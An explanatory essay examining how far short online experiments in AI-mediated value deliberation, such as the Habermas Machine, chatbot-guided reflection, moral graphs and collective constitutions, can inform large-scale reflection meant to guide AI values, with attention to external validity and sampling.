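# What short online experiments in value deliberation show about large-scale reflection to guide AI

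## The question: from an hour online to values for powerful AI

Researchers who study how AI might help people think about values often work on a small scale. For example, five paid strangers join an hour-long online session, type their opinions on a question the researchers picked, read an AI system's interpretation of those opinions, and say where they now stand. Some people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what humans want, imagine a far larger procedure. Humanity would use it to work out its values, and the result would guide AI systems powerful enough to affect everyone, including those who took no part.

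Researchers already run short online experiments in value deliberation and can repeat them soon. Large-scale reflection to guide AI is still only a proposal, so anyone who wants to learn about it in advance has to rely partly on results from these experiments.

Three terms help distinguish the two. Value deliberation is a structured process in which people state, exchange and reconsider views about what ought to be done. Examples include the hour online and a citizens' assembly that meets over several weekends. A reflection procedure is a specified way of getting from people's present values to the values they would hold after more thought, information and discussion. It might consist entirely of value deliberation, or it might involve no discussion at all if an AI system predicted where discussion would lead. Idealized reflection, which nobody has observed, is reflection under conditions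 better than any now available, such as ample time, full information and good faith.

### Why follow reflection and not present opinion

The simplest way to teach an AI system human values would be to ask people many questions about which actions are better, then train the system on their answers. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) explains why those answers might mislead. People answer quickly and with biases, such as a preference for their own group. They often lack the knowledge a question requires. For example, whether an injury amounts to malpractice depends on both medicine and law. Some questions are too large for one person to think through. The paper therefore considers a different standard, the answer a person would give after overcoming these biases, with all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. The paper leaves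 open whether the concept is well defined for real humans, and predicts that people and cultures would still disagree after such reflection.

There is also a formal argument for thinking first. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that refines its values before acting does strictly better than one that doesn't. The proof assumes that refinement takes almost no time or effort, which is a large assumption for a process involving billions of people.

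The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduced it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A respects his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Under the proposal, an AI system would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and would act where those wishes agree. A weak and muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. The programmers would deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Yudkowsky's main reason for looking past present wishes is moral growth. Segregated buses are within living memory, and some practice that seems harmless today may later look just as bad.

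In the long reflection, people would do the thinking themselves, in real time. In a passage that opens the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines humanity first making itself safe from extinction and comparable disasters, then taking its time to consider which future would best fulfil its potential. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes estimates of how long the reflection would last, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the philosopher William MacAskill's "perhaps" a million years.

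Amplification and debate are training methods meant to provide the benefit of long thought in less time. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, passes these to several copies of an AI system, and combines the replies. Developers then train the system to produce the combined answer directly, and the improved system helps the person with harder questions in the next round. If all goes well, the final system answers roughly as an enormous team of copies of that person would. The method depends on many short stretches of thinking adding up to a long one. Christiano and colleagues tested it on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, using a hand-written program in place of the person. They acknowledged that this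 leaves open whether people can break up real questions in this way.

In debate, two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, base the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge can follow a single line of argument to a point they can check. For example, if one system recommends a vacation in Bali and the other objects that the passport will not arrive in time, the first can reply that expedited service takes two weeks. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs in a hidden photograph and still doubt that argument can move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with.

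Critics of these proposals disagree about whether reflection has an endpoint. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) wants AI to follow people's aspirations and not their flaws. It accepts an idealized target but objects to making idealized wants the only test. If an improved humanity came to endorse some well-meant deception, a system that followed its volition would deceive, whereas the paper wants AI to be honest regardless. These disputes affect how experiments should be interpreted, because if people's values do not converge under reflection, agreement among five people after an hour is not an early sign of wider agreement.

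### What it takes for a result to carry over

External validity is the degree to which a study's result holds for people, settings, treatments and outcomes other than those studied. *External Validity* (2015) quotes a version of this four-part list from Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley (1963). *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) takes a later version from Shadish, Cook and Campbell, with the warning that no study design can guarantee external validity. In value deliberation, the people are the participants. The setting includes where and when they meet and what depends on the result. The treatment is the procedure, including its length and the AI system it uses. The outcome is whatever the researchers measure, perhaps a rating given a minute after the session ends, even though they care about a value the person will still hold in ten years.

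Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, distinguish other ways a study can fail by writing a causal claim as "α causes β in γ" and asking which part is false. In their invented example, a lab finds that postcards threatening fines bring more people to jury duty in one California county than plain reminders do. Internal validity concerns "causes", since the people who got the threatening card may have already planned to come. Construct validity concerns α and β, the labels on the cause and the effect. The threatening card may have worked only because it was longer, or the court may have counted excused absences as attendance. External validity concerns γ, the conditions. When the lab repeats the study in a richer county next door, the effect vanishes.

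Researchers studying deliberation can address much of the first worry by randomly assigning who gets an AI mediator and comparing the groups.

Construct validity is harder to establish. If five people agree more after reading an AI-drafted statement, they may have reflected, but they may also have been polite, tired, or impressed by fluent prose. It is also not settled what a deliberation tool should produce. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) points out that some tools are designed to make opinions less extreme, others to improve an individual's moral reasoning, and common-ground systems such as the Habermas Machine to produce statements a whole group will endorse. A tool could therefore succeed by one of these measures and fail by another.

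The economist Charles Manski, in a definition that *External Validity* also quotes, defines an experiment as having external validity if its treatment group shows the same spread of outcomes that an actual program would produce. A team testing a school reform can wait for the program and compare. That comparison isn't yet possible for a reflection procedure that guides powerful AI, because no actual program exists, and its designers may want to know whether an experiment has external validity before they build one.

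### Five conditions that differ

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against generalizing from convenient samples and short artificial tasks, and tells researchers to state the people, tasks and settings to which they mean a finding to apply. Value deliberation experiments have both of those features and a few more. Five conditions stand between them and the target, the large procedure whose result would guide AI:

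- Recruited panels. Participants come from online panels, pools of people who have signed up to take paid studies over the internet. A procedure with a claim on everyone's future has to answer for people who would never sign up, or who have no connection.
- Small groups. Five people can read everything the other four write. Five million cannot, so someone or something has to select and summarize, and whoever controls the summary gains influence that nobody has in a group of five.
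- Short sessions, usually an hour or less. Ord's lower figure for the long reflection is centuries, and a single century has about 877,000 hours.
- Low stakes. The participants lose little if the group reaches a foolish conclusion. People who expected the result to bind them might prepare harder. They might also bargain, exaggerate or organize.
- Selected topics. Researchers choose the questions beforehand, and an hour suits some questions better than others. Yudkowsky's Fred, by contrast, would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask.

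Participants within a single study differ, so researchers can check whether the young respond differently from the old and adjust for an unbalanced sample. They usually can't do the same for session length, because everyone in the study gets the same hour. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, show why a bigger sample does not help. More participants at one site make that site's estimate more precise but add no comparison between sites. In the paper's main application, experiments on small loans in six countries yield at most five independent comparisons, while nine terms describe how the lending environments differ. At least four combinations of those terms would therefore stay undetermined even with perfect data from every country.

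In a two-feature version of the model, the effect of a deliberation procedure is τ = τ₀ + c₁θ₁ + c₂θ₂. Here c₁ is the length of the session and c₂ is the stakes, each coded 0 for low and 1 for high, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the amounts by which length and stakes change the effect. Suppose one study finds that a short session with nothing at stake raises agreement by 5 points, and another finds that a long session with much at stake raises it by 17. The 12-point difference equals θ₁ + θ₂, but it can't be divided between them using these two studies alone. Length might account for all of it, or length might add 30 points while high stakes take away 18. The effect of a long session at low stakes therefore remains unknown, however many people took part.

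We can narrow the range by assuming that neither feature can shift the effect by more than 10 points. Length then adds between 2 and 10 points, and the long, low-stakes session raises agreement by between 7 and 15. A reader who rejects the assumption is left with the original range. The gap between what studies measure and what people want to know is wider when there are five conditions and the target differs on all of them.

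### Three claims a study might support

Suppose a small experiment goes well, meaning that the groups agree more or the participants judge their new views better than their old ones. Someone could cite it as evidence for any of three claims, each stronger than the last.

1. The same procedure works for other people.
2. The procedure works when it runs longer and its result has consequences.
3. The output of the procedure deserves authority over AI.

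Repeating the same hour with different participants can test whether the procedure works for other people, but it provides almost no evidence about whether it would work over a longer period or when the outcome has consequences. A procedure might work equally well with retirees in Ohio and students in Lagos, and still fail once a participant has a reason to lobby the others. To find out, researchers have to change the length and the stakes, preferably one at a time. Even then, the answer may be partial, because an effect can keep its direction in new conditions but lose most of its size.

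The claim that a procedure should have authority over AI is of a different sort, because it does not predict an effect. A procedure could reliably produce agreement, at any length and with any number of people, and the agreement could still be mistaken or unfair to a minority. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes the normative problem of deciding what AI should be aligned with from the epistemic problem of finding out what humans want. Experiments provide evidence mostly about the epistemic problem. Boyarsky and colleagues similarly argue about policy in general that, even when the range of predicted effects is sound, choosing a policy also requires a standard for what counts as good and an attitude toward the remaining uncertainty.

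Evidence can bear on how much authority a procedure should have. Proof that it rewards the best liar would count heavily against it, and people may reasonably give more weight to a process that comes closer to idealized reflection, if anyone can tell which ones do. But moral questions have no known answers to check a procedure against. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests starting with questions where the experimenters know the right answer and the judge does not, then testing whether people who judge well in one domain also judge well in others. Applying this to values means trusting that a skill measured on questions with known answers will carry over to questions without them.

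## Controlled experiments with AI mediators, chatbots and value interviews

Researchers have brought AI into value deliberation in several ways. An AI mediator collects participants' views and drafts statements meant to express common ground. Other systems question people before they meet, or interview them about their values and turn the answers into guidance for a chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people to vote on rules or rank chatbot responses, with little or no discussion. These projects measured different things, so a result such as "groups agreed more" or "89 percent found it fair" means little unless the reader knows what the participants did.

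### An AI mediator for groups of five

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested an AI mediator with 5,734 UK residents. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under idealized conditions would reach agreement.

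A session lasted about an hour and covered three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Before it began, participants rated how far they agreed with a statement on each question. They then spent about 15 minutes per question:

1. Participants had five minutes to write their opinion in private. They could use between 10 and 200 words, and averaged 65.
2. The system drafted several group statements from these opinions. Participants rated how strongly they endorsed each one and how good its argument was, then ranked them.
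3. The system showed everyone the top-ranked statement, and each participant privately wrote a short critique.
4. The system drafted revised statements, and participants rated and ranked those too.
5. Participants chose between the winning first statement and the winning revision, then answered a short survey about whether their view had changed.

Participants rated their positions again after the third question. The evidence on opinion change comes mainly from these two sets of ratings, taken about an hour apart.

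Participants never talked to one another. The mediator went back and forth between them, a method known as caucus mediation. One language model wrote sixteen candidate statements, and a second, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicted how each member of the group would rank them. The system then treated the predictions as ballots in a ranked-choice election and returned the winner. Its training therefore favors statements that people will endorse, whether because they are wise or because they are agreeable.

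To find out whether the task was hard, Tessler and colleagues set up 75 groups of six and made one person in each the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for statements the group preferred. Participants saw one statement from the human mediator and one from the AI system, and preferred the AI's 56 percent of the time. The AI's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at fairly summarizing the opinions or including the minority's view. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the comparison doesn't show how the system would do against professionals.

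Critiques helped too. Across three groups of experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it simply because they had worked on it, so in another experiment everyone wrote critiques, but some statements came from a version of the system that never received them. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

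### How much the groups moved

Tessler and colleagues measured division by what they called group agreement, the gap in percentage points between the shares of a group on the two sides of a question. A group split 80 to 20 scores 60, and an evenly split group scores 0. In the three main experiments, group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points, or about 8 on average. In the first, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

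In a group of five split three to two, the group agreement index is 20. If one person joins the majority, the split becomes four to one and the index rises to 60. One such switch in every fifth round, with nobody else moving, would produce an average gain of 8 points. A neutral person who joined the majority would add 20 points, so the index can also rise without anyone giving up a position. The index ignores strength of feeling, so a move from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" leaves it unchanged.

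Participants' own reports also suggest modest movement. In 60.3 percent of rounds they said their view had not changed, and in 30.1 percent they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. The statement may have expressed what they already thought and added a caveat they accepted. The AI's fluent prose may also have influenced their choice.

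To test whether the mediator caused the gain in group agreement, Tessler and colleagues recruited a further 372 people in 75 groups, who rated each other's opinions instead of AI-drafted statements. Their agreement fell by half a point, a change well within chance, so reading four other people's opinions evidently isn't enough to produce the gain. But the comparison doesn't isolate the AI's effect, because these participants also skipped the critiques and so did less work on each question. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the AI's. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the convergence may come from caucus mediation itself, whoever writes the statement.

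They also checked whether the system gave minority opinions too little weight. They used a language model to place each text on a scale from "agree" to "disagree", then estimated how much weight each statement gave to minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques moved the text towards the minority. Participants tended to move towards the majority instead. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. The team found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far its members moved towards the majority.

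Finally, 200 people chosen by lot to resemble the UK population took part in a "virtual citizens' assembly", with one session a week for three weeks. They discussed nine questions using the same procedure, and group agreement rose by a similar amount. Each question still got only about 15 minutes, and the assembly omitted the expert testimony and fact-finding that citizens' assemblies usually include. Participants could easily have been asked about the first week's questions again in the third session, but the article reports no such measurement.

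*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the team's own retrospective, mentions only the change from before to after deliberation when it summarizes the findings. The team may have run a later follow-up, but these data don't show whether the 8-point change lasted even a day.

### Seven minutes with a chatbot, then ten with strangers

The Habermas Machine writes the text that a group ends up endorsing. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller role for AI, which helped people think before they talked among themselves. The experiment involved 1,173 US participants in 391 groups of three and took about 30 minutes on average.

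Participants began with a short neutral briefing on one of three US policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people on Medicaid to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. They rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. They were then randomly assigned to spend seven minutes chatting with an AI system, reflecting in writing by themselves, or watching an unrelated YouTube video. Everyone rated the policy again, joined a group from the same condition for a ten-minute text chat without AI, and rated the policy a third time.

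In both the chatbot conversation and the written exercise, participants were prompted to give their view and the main reason for it, to separate what they knew from what they were only assuming, and to consider how someone who disagreed might argue. Li and colleagues instructed the chatbot to answer in two or three sentences, without praising or criticizing anyone's position or suggesting that changing one's mind is a sign of good thinking. Because the prompts were the same, comparing the chatbot with the written exercise separates the effect of conversation from the effect of the prompts. The Habermas Machine's control group did not allow a similar separation for mediation.

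The main outcome was the quality of the group chat according to the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme from 2003 for scoring political debate. Li and colleagues adapted it to online chat. Their version scores each relevant message on seven items:

- Engagement: whether the message responds to other people (0 or 1).
- Level of justification: from a bare position to two complete arguments (0 to 3).
- Content of justification: whether the reasons appeal to one group's interests, to the common good, or to neither.
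- Respect for the groups a policy affects (0 to 2).
- Respect for other people's demands (0 to 2).
- Respect for counterarguments: from ignoring them to openly valuing them (0 to 3).
- Constructive politics: from restating a position to proposing a compromise on the policy at hand (0 to 2).

The index measures how well and how courteously people argue, but not whether they reach a better conclusion. A message such as "I'm against it" scores low. One participant scored well by granting that live facial recognition has advantages, objecting that it scans everyone, and proposing searches with a warrant after a crime. A group's score is the average total score of its relevant messages.

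Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than the video groups by d = 0.31, and higher than the groups that had reflected without AI by d = 0.27. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of scores:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ pooled standard deviation

Dividing by the spread lets readers compare results from different scales, but it hides the original units. The effect of d = 0.31 corresponds to 0.23 points per message (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.39), or about one message in four rising by one step on one item. About 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50 percent expected if there were no effect. Reflection without AI made no detectable difference to the discussion.

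The chatbot's advantage over the video rose to d = 0.38 in groups whose members disagreed at the start. In the 88 groups without opposing views, the estimated advantage was close to zero, but with so few groups, a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

Google's Gemma 4 scored the messages and had also acted as the chatbot, which is a little worrying because participants might have picked up turns of phrase from the chatbot that the model then scored highly. Li and colleagues rescored every message with a different Google model, and the two sets of group scores correlated at 0.88. They also asked people to score 108 messages. Human and AI totals correlated at 0.70, but the correlation on respect for groups was only 0.05. The overall score seems usable, but I would put little weight on the item about respect for groups.

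### When opinions changed

Li and colleagues asked for ratings three times, so they could see when people changed them. Between the first and second ratings, 30.1 percent of those who used the chatbot changed their answer, compared with 23.0 percent of those who reflected alone and 17.4 percent of those who watched the video. During the group chat, the video watchers' ratings shifted more than the chatbot users' did. By the end, the average total change was almost the same in all three conditions, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on the seven-point scale, so the chatbot made opinions change earlier but not more overall.

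Of the people who watched an irrelevant video, 17.4 percent still gave a different answer a few minutes later. Some may have been thinking over the briefing, and others may have been unsure between a 4 and a 5. Any study that counts changed answers as reflection needs to subtract a baseline like this. This kind of noise probably doesn't explain the Habermas Machine's result, since the people who only read each other's opinions also answered twice and showed no net gain in agreement.

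The experiment also suggests that ordinary discussion can bring people closer. In Li and colleagues' video condition, where people had no help from AI at any stage, ten minutes of chat narrowed the gap between the most extreme members of a group by 0.37 points. The gap narrowed by 0.45 points after solitary reflection and 0.56 after the chatbot. The Habermas Machine study might seem to show otherwise, because Tessler and colleagues write that division did not fall when participants "directly exchanged views, unmediated", but those participants rated written opinions and never had a conversation. The two teams also used different measures of agreement, so their numbers aren't comparable.

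Li and colleagues note that everyone in a group had prepared in the same way, which would rarely happen outside an experiment. They designed their chatbot to be neutral, so the results don't apply to ordinary commercial chatbots. Even a neutral chatbot might steer opinion in ways they didn't detect. They don't treat a change of opinion as good or bad in itself. Some effects also faded quickly. Just before the discussion, chatbot users reported a better understanding of their opponents' reasons, but after ten minutes of talking, people in all three conditions scored similarly on most of the survey questions.

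### Interviews about values

Both experiments dealt with public policy. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked people directly what should guide an AI system. They recruited 500 Americans, balanced by age, sex and political affiliation, for a process they call Moral Graph Elicitation. The median participant finished in 15 minutes.

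Participants picked one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent wants a ten-year-old to stop playing on the computer and do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should take into account in its answer.

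The interview defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Suppose you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend. You want it to be open, and quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something you care about for its own sake. When participants offered a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good the rule protected, or asked for a story about a time they had lived by it. It then wrote a "values card", with a title and a list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97 percent of participants arrived at a card, including one who had begun by telling the girl that she should do what Jesus would want and that abortion was murder.

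Next, participants read three short stories, written by GPT-4, in which someone moves from one value to another. In the parenting case, for example, a person shifts focus from inspiring discipline to igniting curiosity. Participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers then found the winning values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. Under this method, if people judge B wiser than A and C wiser than B, C also gets some credit for beating A.

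The headline result, that 89 percent of participants thought the graph was fair, comes from a narrower question. Participants saw their own value next to two neighbors, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and said whether their value had ended up in a fair position. They did not assess the whole graph or the behavior of any AI system that followed it. An appendix describes the same 89 percent as endorsing the winning value ahead of their own, which is a much stronger claim, because someone can accept that their value lost fairly and still think the winning value is worse.

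A larger doubt is that the researchers instructed GPT-4 to write the stories so that each change would seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and then asked people whether it was one. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants and that nobody yet knows by how much. A simple test would be to give some participants a story with the same two values in reverse order. If many of them agreed with that story too, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's writing more than wisdom.

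The agreement is also about a less divisive question than it first appears. According to the project's own report, *OpenAI x DFT*, Republicans and Democrats agreed on the values a chatbot should use to answer the girl, despite having different views about abortion. That is useful to people building chatbots, but it gives less reason to expect that longer reflection would bring people together on abortion itself.

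In the same report, 71 percent of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, and 75 percent said they had gained respect for people across the political divide. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies with 300 people each on Polis, a platform where participants vote on short statements from one another. Their process scored higher on every question they considered relevant to legitimacy. But they didn't ask people to rate a position before and after, so the study can't show how much anyone's values changed.

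### Votes and rankings that reached a model

Another experiment used Polis to gather public input and then used that input to train an AI system. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was a collaboration between Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to help write a constitution, meaning a list of principles that developers use to train a chatbot. They told participants in the instructions that the process would produce rules for training an AI chatbot.

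Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with and removed duplicates, irrelevant suggestions and abuse. In all, participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which moderation left 275, and cast 38,252 votes. That comes to about 38 votes per person. (The paper gives 34, which is the number of votes per submitted statement.)

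To choose among the statements, Huang and colleagues sorted voters into two groups with similar voting patterns. For each statement, they estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two probabilities. If 85 percent of both groups agree, the score is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, just below their final cutoff of 0.723. A statement with 95 percent support in one group and 60 percent in the other scores 0.57. Multiplying prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also favors statements that nobody objects to. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the winners are often vague, and cite "The AI should always do the right thing".

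The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one written by Anthropic. The constitutions overlapped by about half, and the public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models performed about equally on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. So public input can change how a model behaves without making it less capable. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its constitution. Their process also didn't specify how the model should resolve conflicts between principles, and much moral disagreement is about such conflicts.

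OpenAI's exercise was more directly connected to models that people use. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company collected views on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking, and scored or wrote criteria for a good answer.

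OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, which participants did not read, and compared its rankings with theirs. The two agreed about 80 percent of the time. That figure depends partly on how the model interprets the Spec, which leaves much open. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which may have influenced its rankings. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

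Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the update covered guidelines on political content. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI lists this among the exercise's limits, along with the need for "more time for deliberation". OpenAI had previously described pilot studies in which it asked around 1,000 people to review model behavior and proposed rules. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, lists collective alignment among the kinds of public feedback the company is investing in, but gives no results from a new round.

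Neither exercise fits the definition of value deliberation very well. Polis users read each other's statements but don't discuss them, and OpenAI's participants worked alone. Neither study tested whether people would vote or rank differently after more thought. But in both, unlike in the Habermas Machine experiments, what people said could affect an AI system.

### The studies side by side

The studies vary little in length and follow-up. Their samples and topics come up again in later comparisons.

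| Study | Sample | Group size | Duration | Stakes | Topics | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues, main experiments | 1,692 UK adults, online panel | Usually 5 | About 1 hour | Pay above the living wage; no decision | UK social and political questions | None after the session |
| Tessler and colleagues, virtual assembly | 200 UK residents, chosen by lot | Up to 5 | Three weekly 1-hour sessions | No decision | Nine UK questions, including immigration and Brexit | None reported |
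| Li and colleagues | 1,173 US participants, online panel | 3 | About 30 minutes | $20 an hour; $2 bonus for the most active | Three US policies | None after the session |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | 500 US participants, online panel | Individual interviews | Median 15 minutes | Trial funded by OpenAI; no model trained in the study | How ChatGPT should answer three prompts | Survey after the process |
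| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | Individual votes on shared statements | About 38 votes each | Votes shaped a research model | Rules for a chatbot | None reported |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Individual rankings | 5 to 20 prompts each | Some changes to the Model Spec | Responses to sensitive prompts | No check of final proposals |

The researchers differ in whether they claim that their procedure works for other people, works over longer periods and with real consequences, or deserves authority over AI. How much they claim has little to do with how long their participants spent thinking.

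Tessler and colleagues think their results would probably hold for other groups and contexts, and the 200-person assembly gives them some evidence for this within the UK. They also suggest uses with much higher stakes, such as contract negotiations and conflict resolution, but have no experimental evidence for these. They do not propose giving the output authority, and say that any real use should be part of a larger deliberative process with carefully chosen participants. Li and colleagues are more cautious and call their results a proof of concept. They propose a shorter version of the procedure for platforms such as Reddit and X, where reflection might take 30 seconds.

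Huang and colleagues claim limited authority for public input. They argue that developers should not decide a model's behavior alone, but warn that a constitution written by US adults is unlikely to represent other publics. OpenAI gives public input some influence but makes the final decision itself. It says more consequential changes would need more deliberation and expert advice.

Klingefjord and colleagues go furthest, proposing the moral graph as a target for training AI systems and hoping that even a superintelligent system could extend it in ways people could check. But they leave open whether the process would work in countries such as Nigeria or China. So they argue for giving the moral graph authority over AI before anyone has shown that the process works in other populations or when the stakes are high. Their project's report, *OpenAI x DFT*, says that participants had judged only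 the process, and that their satisfaction would probably fall once moral graphs had real consequences that some of them disliked.

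## Sample comparisons: do results from paid online participants hold for others?

Who takes part is the easiest of the five conditions to study, because researchers only have to repeat a procedure with new participants. They have seldom done this with deliberation, and most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which people read something alone and then answer questions. Those results usually hold up well with new participants, but there are reasons to expect results from group discussion to hold up less well.

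### Who joins a panel and who finishes

Participants in these experiments have opted in twice, first to a recruitment platform and then to a particular study. Prolific, one of the main platforms, had about 200,000 active users as of a 2024 article for Stanford's business school (Zulkey, 2024). Li and colleagues recruited there to test a chatbot that helps people reflect before a group chat. Nearly 60 percent of their final sample were women, and half were under 35, compared with about 29 percent of American adults in census estimates.

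Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 people and analyzed data from 1,173. Of the 292 left out, 212 never reached the stage where the software formed groups. The other 80 either found no group or were in one that somebody left. The analysis included only groups in which all three members finished, so some of those 80 may have done everything the researchers asked of them.

Live group experiments are especially vulnerable to dropouts. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deliberate Lab*, their paper on the software behind the study, that a single dropout can invalidate a whole group's data. If each participant has a 5 percent chance of leaving partway through, a group of three will stay complete 86 percent of the time, and a group of five 77 percent. The Habermas Machine study has a similar gap, because Tessler and colleagues plotted group agreement only for rounds in which all five members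 gave ratings before and after.

About the same share of people dropped out of Li and colleagues' three conditions, so dropout probably didn't distort the comparison between the chatbot and the irrelevant video. Dropout may still have changed whom the result describes. If people tend to leave when a discussion bores them or when they're outnumbered, the remaining groups will be more patient and agreeable than groups nobody can leave.

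Li and colleagues also wanted at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy in every group, but recruits' opinions on ending federal money for public broadcasters were so lopsided that the researchers had to relax this rule. No opposing views were present in 52.8 percent of the groups discussing that policy, compared with 16.8 percent of those discussing police use of live facial recognition. The chatbot's benefit appeared mainly in groups that disagreed, so the panel's leanings may have influenced the main result as well as the opinions people expressed.

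### Opinions differ between samples, but effects often match

Prolific sells a "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for traits such as age, sex and race. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis tested how well it works for questions about AI in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026). In late 2024 they gave the same survey to 1,510 Americans recruited with that option and to 1,099 recruited through Ipsos and other commercial panels. The second sample also matched the census closely on education and income.

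The Prolific sample and the more representative sample differed on 82 percent of the questions. Prolific participants worried less about the risks of AI and expressed less moral concern for AI systems. They were also more liberal and less religious, and 64 percent of them had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent of the other sample. Support for banning the development of sentient AI was 57 percent on Prolific and 66 percent in the other sample.

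These gaps remained after Pauketat and colleagues adjusted for demographics. The traits they measured, including age, income, politics and experience with AI, explained only about 4 percent of the gap in moral concern for AI. Prolific users must also differ in other ways, but researchers can't adjust for traits they haven't identified. The better sample also came from online panels, so neither sample shows what people who never join a panel think.

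That is a problem for anyone using a panel to find out what people value. But an experiment usually measures how much something changes people's answers, and the change can be the same even when the starting points differ. Suppose an argument raises support for the ban by 5 points in both samples, from 57 to 62 percent on Prolific and from 66 to 71 percent in the other sample. Either sample would give the right effect, although Prolific would still understate support.

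Political scientists have tested many times whether results from paid online participants hold for others. In *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2016) first compared effects in a population-based sample with effects in four kinds of convenience sample, meaning people chosen because they are easy to reach. They then ran 20 experiments on both a population-based sample and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. Many of the effects were similar, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.75. Yanna Krupnikov and Adam Levine (2014) chose treatments they expected to affect some groups more than others. The correlation there was weaker, at 0.41 between MTurk and a sample from the polling company YouGov.

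Effects might match between paid online participants and other people because everyone responds in much the same way. They might also match by luck, if people respond differently but those differences are unrelated to who joins a panel. In that case, effects might not match in the next experiment. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, tried to find out which explanation was right by comparing 27 survey experiments with repeats on MTurk. Most of the originals had used a panel that recruits people through random phone numbers or addresses and gives internet access to those who lack it.

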